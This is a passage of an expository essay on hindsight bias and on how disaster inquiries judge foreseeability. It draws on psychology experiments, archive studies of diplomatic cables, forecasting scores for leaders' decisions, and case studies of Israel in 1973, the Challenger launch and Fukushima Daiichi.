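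The low threshold may be part of the reason. The doubling of the odds that Fischhoff found would raise any estimate between about 5.4% and 10% above a 10% threshold. Many standards for disaster planning are lower still, since a government may have good reason to prepare for something with a 1% chance. Doubling the odds of a 1% event raises its probability to only about 2%, which could pass a low threshold but would not make the event look probable. But the least likely outcome in Fischhoff's first experiment had an average estimate of 6.3%, and the effect grew as outcomes became less likely, so it may not stay at a doubling for much rarer events.

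### From students to inquiries

Disasters are both unlikely and harmful, and the evidence suggests that harm increases the bias. In one experiment, participants judged a therapist whose patient had attacked somebody. According to doc.surf's *Hindsight bias*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, those told of serious injuries were more likely to call the therapist negligent and rated the attack as more foreseeable. The severity of the injuries was no evidence of how easily the therapist could have predicted the attack. Blank and colleagues describe the findings on the effect of surprise as mixed.

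The bias can also run the other way in people who may be blamed, because it is comforting for them to think that nobody could have seen the bad result coming. Witnesses who were responsible for a failed plan therefore have a motive to underrate how foreseeable the disaster was, while the people running the inquiry tend to overrate it. These errors might partly cancel out, but no experiment shows that they do.

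Expertise does not fully protect people from the effect of knowing the outcome. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1981) gave physicians a case history and four possible diagnoses. Those told that an unlikely diagnosis was correct rated it far more probable than those not told which was correct. Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Of these studies, this one is closest to the work of an inquiry, because the reviewers were professionals judging colleagues from written records.

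Judges, who often chair inquiries, can show hindsight bias without letting it change their rulings. Rachlinski and two colleagues (2011) asked more than 900 American judges whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had uncovered evidence thought it had been likelier to succeed, but they ruled much as the other judges did. The rules on searches are detailed and familiar, which may have kept the bias out of the rulings. Members of an inquiry into a pandemic or a war have no comparable rules for deciding what officials should have foreseen.

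Laboratory studies differ from inquiries most in the amount of material. Fischhoff's students had about a dozen facts and finished in under half an hour, whereas the staff of an inquiry such as Hallett's sort through many thousands of documents. Even if every document is dated, somebody has to choose which ones matter, and the ratings of the Gurkha passage show that knowing the outcome changes that choice. An investigator who makes thousands of decisions about relevance might accumulate more bias than a student who makes twelve.

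Oeberst and colleagues (2018) looked for hindsight bias in longer texts with many writers by comparing versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after the events they described. Most of the later versions contained no trace of the bias, but articles about disasters did. People who had not known of a disaster saw it as more foreseeable after reading a biased article. Published reports may spread hindsight bias in the same way, including to people who later use them to train planners.

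### What helps and what doesn't

Warning people about hindsight bias is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't work. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect". In the drawbridge study, Kamin and Rachlinski told another group to guard against hindsight, and 56% of them found the city negligent, compared with 57% of those who were not warned. Since 1984 the US Supreme Court has instructed judges who review a defence lawyer's work to make every effort to set hindsight aside. The experiments give little reason to expect such an instruction to have much effect. Similarly, if an inquiry report acknowledges the danger of hindsight in its opening pages, that is no evidence that the inquiry's members avoided it.

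Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that this reduced the bias, and Arkes and colleagues got similar results in 1988 when they had neuropsychologists give a reason for each possible diagnosis. But Sanna and colleagues (2002) found that asking for ten alternatives made the actual outcome seem more inevitable, apparently because people who struggled to think of ten concluded that there were few. Blank and colleagues say that substantially reducing the bias usually takes great effort.

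Hindsight bias also depends on how the outcome is explained. Wasserman and colleagues (1991) told some readers of the Gurkha passage that an unexpected downpour in the dry season had changed the course of the fighting, and the bias disappeared. Readers told that the discipline of the British troops had brought victory were as biased as ever. Members of an inquiry spend years looking for causes in what people did and believed, which is the kind of explanation that left the bias intact. Asking at each step how much was due to luck might help, though Wasserman's readers were told about the luck and did not have to identify it themselves.

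Withholding the outcome is the only complete remedy, because people cannot be influenced by an outcome they don't know. A hospital could do this easily by giving reviewers notes that stop before the patient recovers or dies. Reviewers would already know the outcome of a famous disaster such as the start of the Yom Kippur War, so investigators would have to disguise the case, as researchers have done with a few historical ones. The person who prepares the file would still know the outcome and might include too many of the facts that turned out to matter. There is some evidence that a simpler measure can reduce outcome bias. Sezer and others (2016), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, weakened it by drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking them to evaluate the decision.

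### Why an average cannot convict an inquiry

These experiments suggest that the average person who knows an outcome will usually overrate how foreseeable it was, even while trying not to. This holds for professionals as well as students, though the size of the effect varies a great deal. Readers therefore have reason to be less confident in any inquiry's conclusion that the signs were clear.

The experimental evidence doesn't show that a given inquiry was wrong. An experimenter can measure the bias only by comparing people who know the outcome with similar people who don't, and the Agranat Commission had no such comparison group. Suppose an inquiry's report implies that a careful official would have put the chance of disaster at 40%. Fischhoff's average suggests halving the odds, which reduces that to about 25%. But knowing the outcome multiplied the odds by between 1.2 and 3.5 in his comparisons,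 so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 16% to 36%, and the inquiry's members may already have made some allowance for hindsight. Depending on the cost of a precaution, all or none of these probabilities might have justified it.

Some findings also involve no estimate of probability, such as the finding in Hallett's report that there was no SARS plan. Knowing the outcome probably influenced her decision to look for that plan instead of one for floods, and may have influenced how serious she thought the gap was. Showing that she misjudged its seriousness would require evidence from before 2020 of how officials who did not know the outcome interpreted the same risk assessments.

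## Tests of whether warnings stood out at the time

Judgements that officials recorded before they knew the outcome can show whether a warning stood out at the time. The events of 1979, for example, cannot have influenced a diplomat who marked a telegram as urgent in 1978. Researchers can search such records by computer, compare a leader's estimates with those of colleagues, or give an old file to people who do not know what happened next. With each method, researchers who know the outcome still make some of the decisions, such as which case to study and which documents count.

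### Nearly two million cables

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can tell which events historians will later think important, because that depends on events that have not happened yet. He thought that even an "ideal chronicler" who knew everything about the present and the past would fail. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and three colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on 1,952,029 cables (telegrams) that the US State Department exchanged with its embassies and consulates between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians selected 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for its official record of American foreign policy.

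The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time with a score based on 22 pieces of information attached to it. A label marking a cable for the president or the secretary of state raised the score, as did a secret classification, while a label for routine administration lowered it. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and decided how much each label should count.

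Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned major events such as the Iranian revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. When the researchers mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the scores separated the two groups well. They reached an F1 of 0.86 out of 1, a measure that is high only if a method finds most of the chosen cables and picks few others. Picking every cable would have given 0.67. But F1 fell to 0.33 with 50 other cables for each chosen one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 with all 1,132.

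The researchers also built a computer model as a stand-in for Danto's chronicler. They trained it on the text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978, and on which of those cables the historians had chosen. They then tested whether it could identify the 168 cables that the historians had chosen out of 321,654 from 1979.

| Method | Cables picked out | Of these, chosen by historians | Share of the 168 found |
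|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the labels of the time | 770 | 17 (2.2%) | 10% |
| Computer model | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 16% |

Both methods did far better than chance, since 770 cables picked at random would have included 0.4 chosen ones on average. The labels of the time were about 43 times as likely to mark a chosen cable as any other. Someone reading only the cables that officials marked as important in 1979 would have had a manageable number to read but would have missed 90% of the chosen ones, whereas the invented screen for warnings missed only 10% of the true warnings.

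Only three of the 17 chosen cables that the labels picked out were also among the model's 27. One cable, "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge", ranked in the model's top 0.03% although its sender had not marked it urgent. Risi and Sharma think a similar model with a lower threshold might find more than 80% of the chosen cables, though it would also pick out many more of the other cables.

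These figures understate the model's performance because diplomats often sent several cables on one subject, and the historians had no reason to print them all. Of the model's 173 apparent mistakes, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly picked out. The figures also overstate how well each method would have worked in 1979, because the researchers reported results at the cut-off that worked best on that year's cables, which nobody could have known at the time.

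A cable can also matter to historians without warning of anything. Of the cables the historians chose, the one the model scored second lowest was part of a review of a rule against hiring gay people, and it became important mainly because attitudes changed. The experiment therefore measures something broader than the ability to spot a coming disaster, and its percentages may not apply to warnings. The results do count against the extreme view that important messages look exactly like unimportant ones beforehand.

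### Two surprises in 1979

The fall of the shah of Iran in early 1979 is a standard example of an intelligence failure. In *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) combined a close reading of memoirs and State Department documents with a computer analysis of the documents as a whole, which measured cable traffic and the sentiment of the wording, among other things. They found that American officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress how serious the situation was until too late, while officials in Washington were distracted by other events.

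This evidence suggests that the information was available but that the people who had it did not single it out. Analyzing whole sets of documents helps because quoting a few striking cables cannot support that conclusion. However, Connelly and colleagues studied one revolution, which they picked because it was a famous failure, and knowing when the shah fell makes it much easier to say what was "too late". One of them, Robert Jervis, had also judged the case before. He was the main writer of a 186-page study of the failure for the CIA in spring 1979, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute.

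Quiet years provide a better comparison. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, used State Department cables about Iran and Afghanistan to test the belief that the signs are always there beforehand. Betts shares this belief, which Wirtz has called the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". The study treated 1973 to the mid-1970s as a period of success, when neither country had a crisis like the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

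After discarding duplicates and unreadable cables, they had about 14,200 on Afghanistan and 31,300 on Iran. Their test of "signals in the noise" had four steps:

1. A language model turned each cable into 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar numbers.
2. The researchers divided the cables into overlapping periods of 90 days.
3. Within each period, a program looked for outliers, meaning cables that did not belong to any group of similar ones.
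4. The researchers repeated this with nine combinations of settings and kept only the outliers that at least three had found.

They also tested the idea of "connecting the dots". For every 30 days of cables, they calculated the average meaning and how widely the cables varied, then used a program to look for abrupt changes in either.

Outliers were slightly more common in the first half of the period than in the second, and they did not cluster before the crises. Cables from 1974 and 1975 described instability under the Afghan president, Mohammed Daoud, and growing Soviet influence over his army. Cables from 1973 and 1976 described unrest among Iranian students. Anyone who had raised the alarm over these cables would have been wrong for years. Abrupt changes in subject matter became more frequent as the crises approached, especially for Afghanistan, but they were no more dramatic than earlier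 ones.

Kern and colleagues conclude that the First Law does not hold uniformly, but their results support a narrower claim. They found as many odd cables in 1974 as in 1979, so an analyst could not have told from oddness alone which year's signs to believe. The finding does not show that signs were missing in 1979. The narrower claim matters more to a planner trying to identify a faulty assumption.

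The method is crude. One strong outlier was about the trade in dried apricots, and a program that measures unusual wording would miss a crucial fact in an ordinary-looking cable. Kern and colleagues had only diplomatic cables, classified no higher than "secret" and with some passages removed, whereas analysts at the time also had military and intelligence reports. They ran no formal statistical tests, partly because nobody can date the point at which success became failure. They also say that the number of outliers differed between periods but the ratio of signal to noise was roughly constant, which suggests that any difference between the periods was small.

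CIA veterans disagree about whether the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was an intelligence failure. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official who later led the agency, wrote that officials had foreseen the growing Soviet involvement well in advance. Douglas MacEachin called the case an intelligence failure because the size of the invasion surprised policymakers. Analysts had expected Soviet forces to intervene gradually. Soviet leaders did not decide to invade until December 1979, so a cable from that summer could have reported the danger and the build-up but not the decision.

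### Scoring a leader against the advisers

An archive can show that a warning existed without showing whether a sensible official would have believed it. In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose judging leaders by how well they anticipated consequences compared with other people who faced the same question with similar information. They call this relative foresight.

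Forecasters need to be compared on the same events because some events are harder to predict than others. A forecaster in the Atacama Desert, where it almost never rains, will be right more often than a more skilled one on Mount Washington, where the weather is changeable. Nobody can calculate how hard it was to predict the outcome of a war, but if several well-informed people made predictions about it, a researcher can at least see whose were closer.

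The calculation works as follows:

1. Choose a question that events later answered with a yes or a no.
2. Collect the probability the leader gave and the probabilities that similarly informed colleagues gave.
3. Give each person a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A lower score is better.
4. Subtract the leader's score from the group's average and divide by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive result means that the leader did better than average.
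5. Repeat this for many decisions and average the results.

Friedman and Zeckhauser apply it to the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, on 2 May 2011. Before approving the raid, President Barack Obama heard several estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in the compound, and settled on fifty-fifty himself. The last column of the table shows what each person would have scored if bin Laden had been somewhere else.

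| Estimate from | Chance that bin Laden was there | Brier score, since he was | Brier score if he had not been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the CIA's bin Laden unit | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Other officials (upper figure) | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Other officials (lower figure) | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Michael Morell, CIA deputy director | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Obama | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CIA team told to be sceptical | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
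| Average | 66% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Obama's score was 0.74 standard deviations worse than the average. His most celebrated success is therefore slight evidence against his foresight, but not against his decision, since a 50% chance may have been enough to justify the raid.

If the compound had belonged to somebody else, the same estimate on the same evidence would have put Obama about 0.8 standard deviations ahead. Judging from a single case can thus reintroduce outcome bias. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that one case is weak evidence, and compare relying on it to judging a poker player by one hand. They propose averaging over many cases, but do not do this for Obama or anyone else.

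Their other main case is the Afghan Surge, Obama's decision in December 2009 to send 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan. The Surge failed to contain the Taliban, and most people now consider it a mistake. Nobody recorded numerical estimates, but the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the leading generals supported the plan, while Obama doubted through months of meetings that it would work. Friedman and Zeckhauser count his doubts in his favour. He still approved the plan, and they argue that nobody can prove this was the wrong choice, because the answer depends on how much he should have valued a small chance of success.

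Some of the evidence for the president's doubts comes from a memoir he published in 2020, and people tend to remember their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they were. Friedman and Zeckhauser trust the passage because it makes him look worse for having approved a plan he doubted. There is also some evidence from the time, when supporters of the plan leaked the commander's request to the *Washington Post* and publicly lobbied for it. They would have had less reason to do this if the president had been keen.

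The method can also be applied to the Egyptian side in 1973. Most of Sadat's advisers thought it foolish to attack a stronger enemy. When his war minister would not draw up plans for the limited attack Sadat wanted, Sadat dismissed him. By one account, Sadat put the chance of success as high as 30%. The war did lead to negotiations, so he had better relative foresight than his staff. Israeli analysts who thought an attack made no sense for Egypt largely agreed with Egypt's own senior officers. The Israelis' error was easier to make than it looks, because to avoid it they had to predict that Sadat would overrule his experts.

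On the Israeli side, Zeira rated war as very unlikely in both May and October 1973, and would score well for the first judgement and badly for the second. An inquiry into October alone would miss half of this short record. A fuller record might still favour the officers who raised the alarm, since being wrong in October did far more harm. However, Friedman and Zeckhauser count all decisions equally because they see no objective way to weigh importance.

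Relative foresight has a more basic weakness as a way to find unexamined assumptions. If everyone in a group shares an assumption, they will all give similar probabilities and nobody will stand out. The method would therefore have been little use in Britain before 2020, when hardly any officials questioned the focus on influenza. Researchers would have to compare the group with outsiders, such as planners in countries that SARS had hit, but those outsiders had different information.

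### When surprise is excusable

Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, set out criteria for judging when a whole government's surprise is excusable. They first separate how surprised officials were from whether they should have been. Surprise has three dimensions: how far the event contradicted what officials believed, how many of its features they had failed to expect, and how many officials it surprised.

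They advise measuring surprise from records made just after the event, since people later misremember how surprised they were. Analysts may understate their surprise because being surprised implies that they did their job badly, while leaders may exaggerate theirs to explain why they did not act.

The next step is to judge performance on six criteria, three for analysts and three for decision-makers. The table applies them to Israel in 1973.

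| Who | Criterion | Israel before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Accuracy | Military Intelligence rated an attack as improbable |
| Analysts | Timeliness | Clear notice came only on the morning of the attack |
| Analysts | Convincingness | The reassuring estimates persuaded ministers, and Keniezer's doubts did not reach them |
| Decision-makers | Attention and priority | Meir met her advisers about the threat on 3 October |
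| Decision-makers | Openness to unwelcome claims | Dayan thought Hussein was exaggerating but reinforced the Golan |
| Decision-makers | Acceptance of the analysis | Meir accepted the estimate she received |

By these criteria the ministers did reasonably well, and were surprised largely because they trusted their analysts. This roughly matches the findings of the Agranat Commission, which put most of the blame on army officers. The result also shows that the criteria depend on one another, since a minister scores well for accepting a wrong analysis. Ikani and colleagues recognise this and say that nobody should judge analysts and decision-makers in isolation.

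Three sets of circumstances should then raise or lower what an inquiry expects of them:

- The difficulty of the case. It is harder to foresee a sharp break with the past, a fast-moving event or a threat that an enemy is hiding. Warnings also carry less weight if their source has a poor record. In 2008 Western governments hesitated to believe Georgia about Russia's intentions because Georgia had a reputation for crying wolf.
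- The capabilities officials already had. An agency may lack experts, sources or a procedure for assessing that kind of threat. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, many European countries complained that they had lost most of their Russia specialists since the Cold War.
- The political environment. A new government, or several other crises at once, leaves less time for warnings. The crisis in Ukraine began while European leaders were still dealing with the euro and the Arab uprisings.

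Ikani and colleagues treat these as only partial excuses. They expect governments to set aside some time and money for thinking about future threats even when busy. A shortage of experts is also a weaker excuse for the ministers who cut the experts' posts than for the analysts who remained.

Egypt's deception and the false alarm in May gave Israeli officers some grounds for saying the warnings were hard to interpret. But they had the aerial photographs, so they could not claim that they lacked access to the evidence.

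The framework rests on studies of six crises, from the Rwandan genocide of 1994 to the rise of Islamic State, and on more than 170 interviews over 11 years. All six crises happened, so the researchers cannot say how often analysts in quiet years were just as late or unconvincing. They also give no weights for combining the criteria, so two inquiries could apply the same criteria and reach different verdicts. The framework mainly helps by making investigators specify which part of the performance they are criticising and consider the excuses before they reach a verdict.

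### Replays with the outcome withheld

A more direct test is to give the old evidence to people who do not know what happened next. One example is the training exercise that made Gordon doubt whether analysts could have foreseen the 1973 war. Every Israeli intelligence cadet reads reports very much like those available before that war, changed just enough to hide where they came from, and estimates the chance of an attack. Year after year the cadets apparently fail to predict one, although they have learned the lessons of 1973.

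Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in the Israeli Intelligence Corps. She gives no numbers and doesn't include the army's own results, so it is unclear how many cadets have taken part, what probabilities they gave or what counts as failing. A cadet who put the chance of war at 20% would have failed to predict it, but the same estimate in 1973 might have given Meir a good reason to call up some reservists. Cadets also have less experience than the officers of 1973, and whoever prepared the file knew which reports had turned out to matter.

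If the account is right, it is still some of the best evidence that the signs in October 1973 did not stand out. The cadets have good reason to be suspicious, and they may be more alert to a surprise attack than officers were at the time. The exercise could show more if half the cadets received a disguised file from October 1973 and half received one from May 1973, when no attack came. If both groups gave similar probabilities of war, the October signs were not distinctive. If the October group gave much higher ones, the Agranat Commission was right that the deployment should have looked different, even if most cadets still thought war unlikely.

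Historians can make predictions without knowing the answers, because they have not seen every document. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, call for historians to state what they expect unseen evidence to show and then check. Historians already make such predictions without saying so. One concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had ceased to matter by 1940, but records that came to light later showed that the debts caused friction for decades.

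Gill and colleagues suggest four ways to test historians' predictions against documents. A historian can add explicit predictions to an article, with a level of confidence for each, or publish predictions before visiting an archive. Others can compare predictions in older books with newly released files. The most ambitious idea is a tournament in which contestants predict the contents of documents the organisers have already seen.

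This is a proposal, and they report no results from it. Forecasting research suggests that historians should expect to perform poorly. In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, social scientists predicted trends in areas such as depression and political polarisation no more accurately than a sample of ordinary Americans.

The method would suit the unsettled argument about British planning. Someone who thinks that doubts about the influenza plan were more pointed than doubts about plans for floods or power cuts could publish that prediction now, with a rule for scoring how pointed a doubt is. The UK National Archives keeps many government files closed for twenty years, so many of those from 2013 should open in about 2033. Whoever made the prediction would still know which disaster had happened, but could no longer choose evidence to fit the prediction.

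Language models offer another way to replay a case. Some researchers have started training them only on text written before a chosen date, hoping to exclude any knowledge of what happened afterwards. Such a model could assess the same file hundreds of times, along with files from quiet years, which would be too tedious for a group of cadets. Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1973 is a poor substitute, because it was trained on thousands of later accounts of the war. Fischhoff's students were in much the same position when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

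Later knowledge can still leak into a model whose training text is restricted by date. A scanned book from 1970 may have a preface from 1990, and a rewritten web page may still carry the date of its first version. People today also choose which old documents to digitise, and they may prefer those about events that became famous. If engineers later train the model to answer questions, their examples may also contain modern knowledge.

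The archive studies have weaker versions of the same fault. Risi and Sharma's model was trained only on material from 1978 or earlier, but it learned which cables mattered from choices historians made decades later. The language model that Kern and colleagues used to compare cables was almost certainly trained on text written after 1979. This may not have affected their results much, since they used the model to measure similarity, not to make predictions, but nobody can rule out a larger effect.

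A researcher can test whether later information has leaked into a model meant to be trained only on text from before a cut-off date by asking it about things nobody could have known by then. If it answers correctly, its predictions are not evidence of foresight. Even if it doesn't, leaked text may still have slightly shifted its predictions toward dangers that turned out to be real, so it is safer to test it on feared disasters that never happened as well as on those that did. If a model without leaks flags nothing in a file, it may have been trained on too little text, and a skilled official with secret reports and years of experience might have done better.

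### A checklist for claims of foresight

Somebody who reads that planners could have identified a faulty assumption beforehand can ask these questions:

- Is there a dated record of the doubt from before the event? A recollection from afterwards is much weaker evidence.
- Did the doubt concern the assumption that failed, or was it a general complaint about the plan?
- How many other assumptions attracted equally strong doubts at the time, and did anyone look for them?
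- Did similar doubts appear in years when nothing went wrong?
- What did other people with the same information think, including people outside the organisation?
- How often had the same person or method raised a false alarm?
- Would readers who do not know the outcome pick out the same assumption from a full file that also contains the irrelevant material?
- Could officials have checked the assumption with what they had, or did the decisive fact not yet exist?

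## Two disasters checked against their records: Challenger and Fukushima

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in 2011 left records full enough to answer many of those questions. In both cases engineers had written about the danger beforehand, so at least some of the information was available. People still disagree about whether it stood out and whether acting on it would have been worthwhile.

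### The night before the launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two O-rings, loops of rubber-like material. The second ring was a backup for the first.

Thiokol's engineers inspected the boosters after each flight and sometimes found that gas had eroded a primary ring or blown past it. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) reconstructed what the engineers knew; Boisjoly had been one of them. The most alarming leak came in January 1985, after days of exceptional cold in Florida. Gas got past the primary ring in two joints and left burnt black grease in front of the backup rings. The engineers calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

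Boisjoly suspected that the cold had made the rings too stiff to seal in time. About a month later his colleague Arnie Thompson tested the idea by squeezing an O-ring between two plates, then moving the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to a Thiokol vice-president that a leak in the wrong joint would cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

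On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature between 26°F and 29°F at launch. In a three-hour teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. Their managers passed this on to NASA, which asked them to reconsider. The managers then conferred among themselves and approved the launch, although some engineers objected vehemently.

The evidence that night was more mixed than it looks now. The rings on an October 1985 flight had also leaked, though less, at a temperature of 75°F. The rings had held in four ground test firings at 47°F to 50°F. The damage had appeared in different joints and at different points around them, so the engineers had also suspected the reformulated putty that protected the rings and the pressure used in leak tests. They had asked for tests of the putty, but nobody approved any.

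### The flights that were missing from the chart

According to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989), a plot of earlier flights played an important part in the teleconference. It showed only the seven flights on which gas had damaged rings in the joints between segments. The temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F. The coldest and warmest flights had the most damage, so some participants saw no effect of temperature.

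The plot left out the 16 flights without damage, all of which had launched at 66°F or above. Among the 23 flights whose boosters engineers could inspect, all four at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. Selecting cases by their outcome is usually associated with false patterns, but here it hid the link between cold and damage.

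Dalal and colleagues already knew that temperature mattered, because the presidential commission on the accident had blamed the cold. Analysts in 1985 would have had several other possible causes to check. If they had tested ten variables with no effect, chance would have produced a pattern this strong in at least one of them only about 4% of the time, so the effect of temperature would probably still have stood out.

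Dalal and colleagues fitted a curve relating temperature to the chance of damage, and combined it with estimates of how often damage would lead to a complete failure of the joint. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. The 31°F estimate is uncertain because they had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

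The difference of 11 percentage points means that waiting for a 60°F day was worthwhile if losing the shuttle would be more than about nine times as bad as the delay. For someone who thought the engineers had only a one-in-ten chance of being right about the cold, the loss would have had to be about 91 times as bad. Losing a shuttle and seven lives was far worse than 91 times the harm of a delay.

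### What the engineers could have shown

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, made the missing flights famous. He argued in *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. None of the 13 charts they prepared for the teleconference related damage to temperature across all the flights, and 92% of the temperatures were missing. He thought nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had shown every flight on a single graph.

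Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers knew the ring temperatures for only two flights, those of January and October 1985, both of which had leaks. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed the data they needed, including the air temperature at each launch, but he received none of it. To estimate ring temperatures from air temperatures, the engineers would also have had to work out how long each shuttle had stood in the cold. At the January 1985 launch, the air was at 64°F but the rings were at 53°F. Robison and colleagues accuse Tufte of mixing the two kinds of temperature on his graph. They also say that he scored damage to the rings in general, whereas the engineers feared that a ring would not seal at all.

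This reply is hard to reconcile with the account by Dalal and colleagues, because a plot of seven damaged flights requires seven temperatures. Boisjoly was also defending his own conduct. But if the engineers had only two temperatures, Tufte's criticism applies to the people who could have supplied the rest. About four months passed between Boisjoly's request and the accident, enough time to collect weather records for 24 launches.

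NASA's attitude to statistics may be part of the reason nobody did. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) says the agency resisted calculating the probability of failure, and quotes its former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". The methods were not new. In 1988 a committee of the National Academies applied trend analysis to the same O-ring data as an example of what NASA could do.

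### A risk that NASA had accepted under its own rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules, but found that the supposed violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Members of the presidential commission, for example, had taken NASA's waivers for reckless exceptions, but the waivers were part of a formal procedure.

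Vaughan found that whenever a joint was damaged, officials formally acknowledged the danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. She called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that behaviour that looks plainly wrong to outsiders becomes normal to the people doing it. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it.

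The measurements Robison and colleagues report show how this could happen. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches, and engineers then judged later damage against that figure. In April 1985 erosion reached 0.068 inches, and on another flight that year gas burned through a primary ring, eroding it by 0.171 inches. The last two cases were in the nozzle joint, which had a safer backup. After each problem, engineers looked for a cause and made a correction, and the shuttle kept returning safely. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA's confidence grew because the fixes seemed to work.

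Twenty-four safe returns were weak evidence of safety, however. If each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still return safely about 62% of the time. NASA's leaders had a harder choice in August 1985, when Thiokol briefed them on the seals and they decided to keep flying while engineers redesigned the joint. Stopping would have delayed flights by about two years. After that decision, the engineers felt unable to argue again for stopping all flights and could only ask for a temperature limit.

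Vaughan's finding counts against the idea that the assumption was unexamined. The belief that the joints were an acceptable risk was repeatedly tested and accepted in writing. Engineers doubted that a cold launch was as safe as the others, but managers overruled them. NASA would have learned nothing new about either belief from a list of assumptions. A complete table of flights could have helped, as could a rule requiring managers to show that an unusually cold launch was safe, rather than requiring engineers to show that it was unsafe.

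It is less certain whether the normalization of deviance is dangerous in general. According to her publisher, Vaughan saw a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. But because both cases were disasters, they do not show how often such a process ends in disaster.

### The 2008 estimate at Fukushima

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that reached about 13 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had built the plant's main reactor buildings on ground 10 metres above the reference sea level, after cutting down a natural bluff about 30 metres high. The water disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down, and hydrogen explosions damaged reactor buildings.

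Japanese experts had published two conflicting views of the tsunami danger in 2002. In February the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a method for calculating the tsunami that each nuclear plant should expect. The method assumed that the ocean trench off Fukushima contained no source of large tsunamis, and TEPCO used it to calculate a height of 5.7 metres. In July the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment. It estimated a chance of about 20% that an earthquake like one that killed 22,000 people in 1896 would happen along the trench within 30 years, anywhere from the Sanriku coast in the north to Boso, near Tokyo.

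TEPCO later asked a subsidiary to combine the two by placing the 1896 earthquake off Fukushima and applying the civil engineers' method. The subsidiary reported a tsunami height of up to 15.707 metres in spring 2008, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), the decision that ended the criminal case against former TEPCO executives. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) gives 8.4 to 10.2 metres for the company's calculations from the same assessment. The court's figure is for the south side of the site, so the two figures probably refer to different places.

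Sakae Muto, the executive in charge, decided that TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment, and would build defences if the society found they were needed. He told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, about the decision in early August 2008. TEPCO was still waiting for the society's answer in November 2010, when its staff told a conference that they had confirmed the plant's safety with the 2002 method. The company reported the 15.7-metre estimate to the government on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

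TEPCO executives delayed and rejected measures that employees had requested, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* by CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power.

### Whether the estimate stood out

The case for the executives is that the assessment was one opinion among several. In March 2003 the Headquarters, which published it, rated its confidence in both the location and the probability of these earthquakes as "somewhat low". Local governments and nuclear regulators had not fully adopted the assessment in their plans. The 15.7-metre figure also combined two documents that conflicted on whether such an earthquake could begin off the coast of Fukushima.

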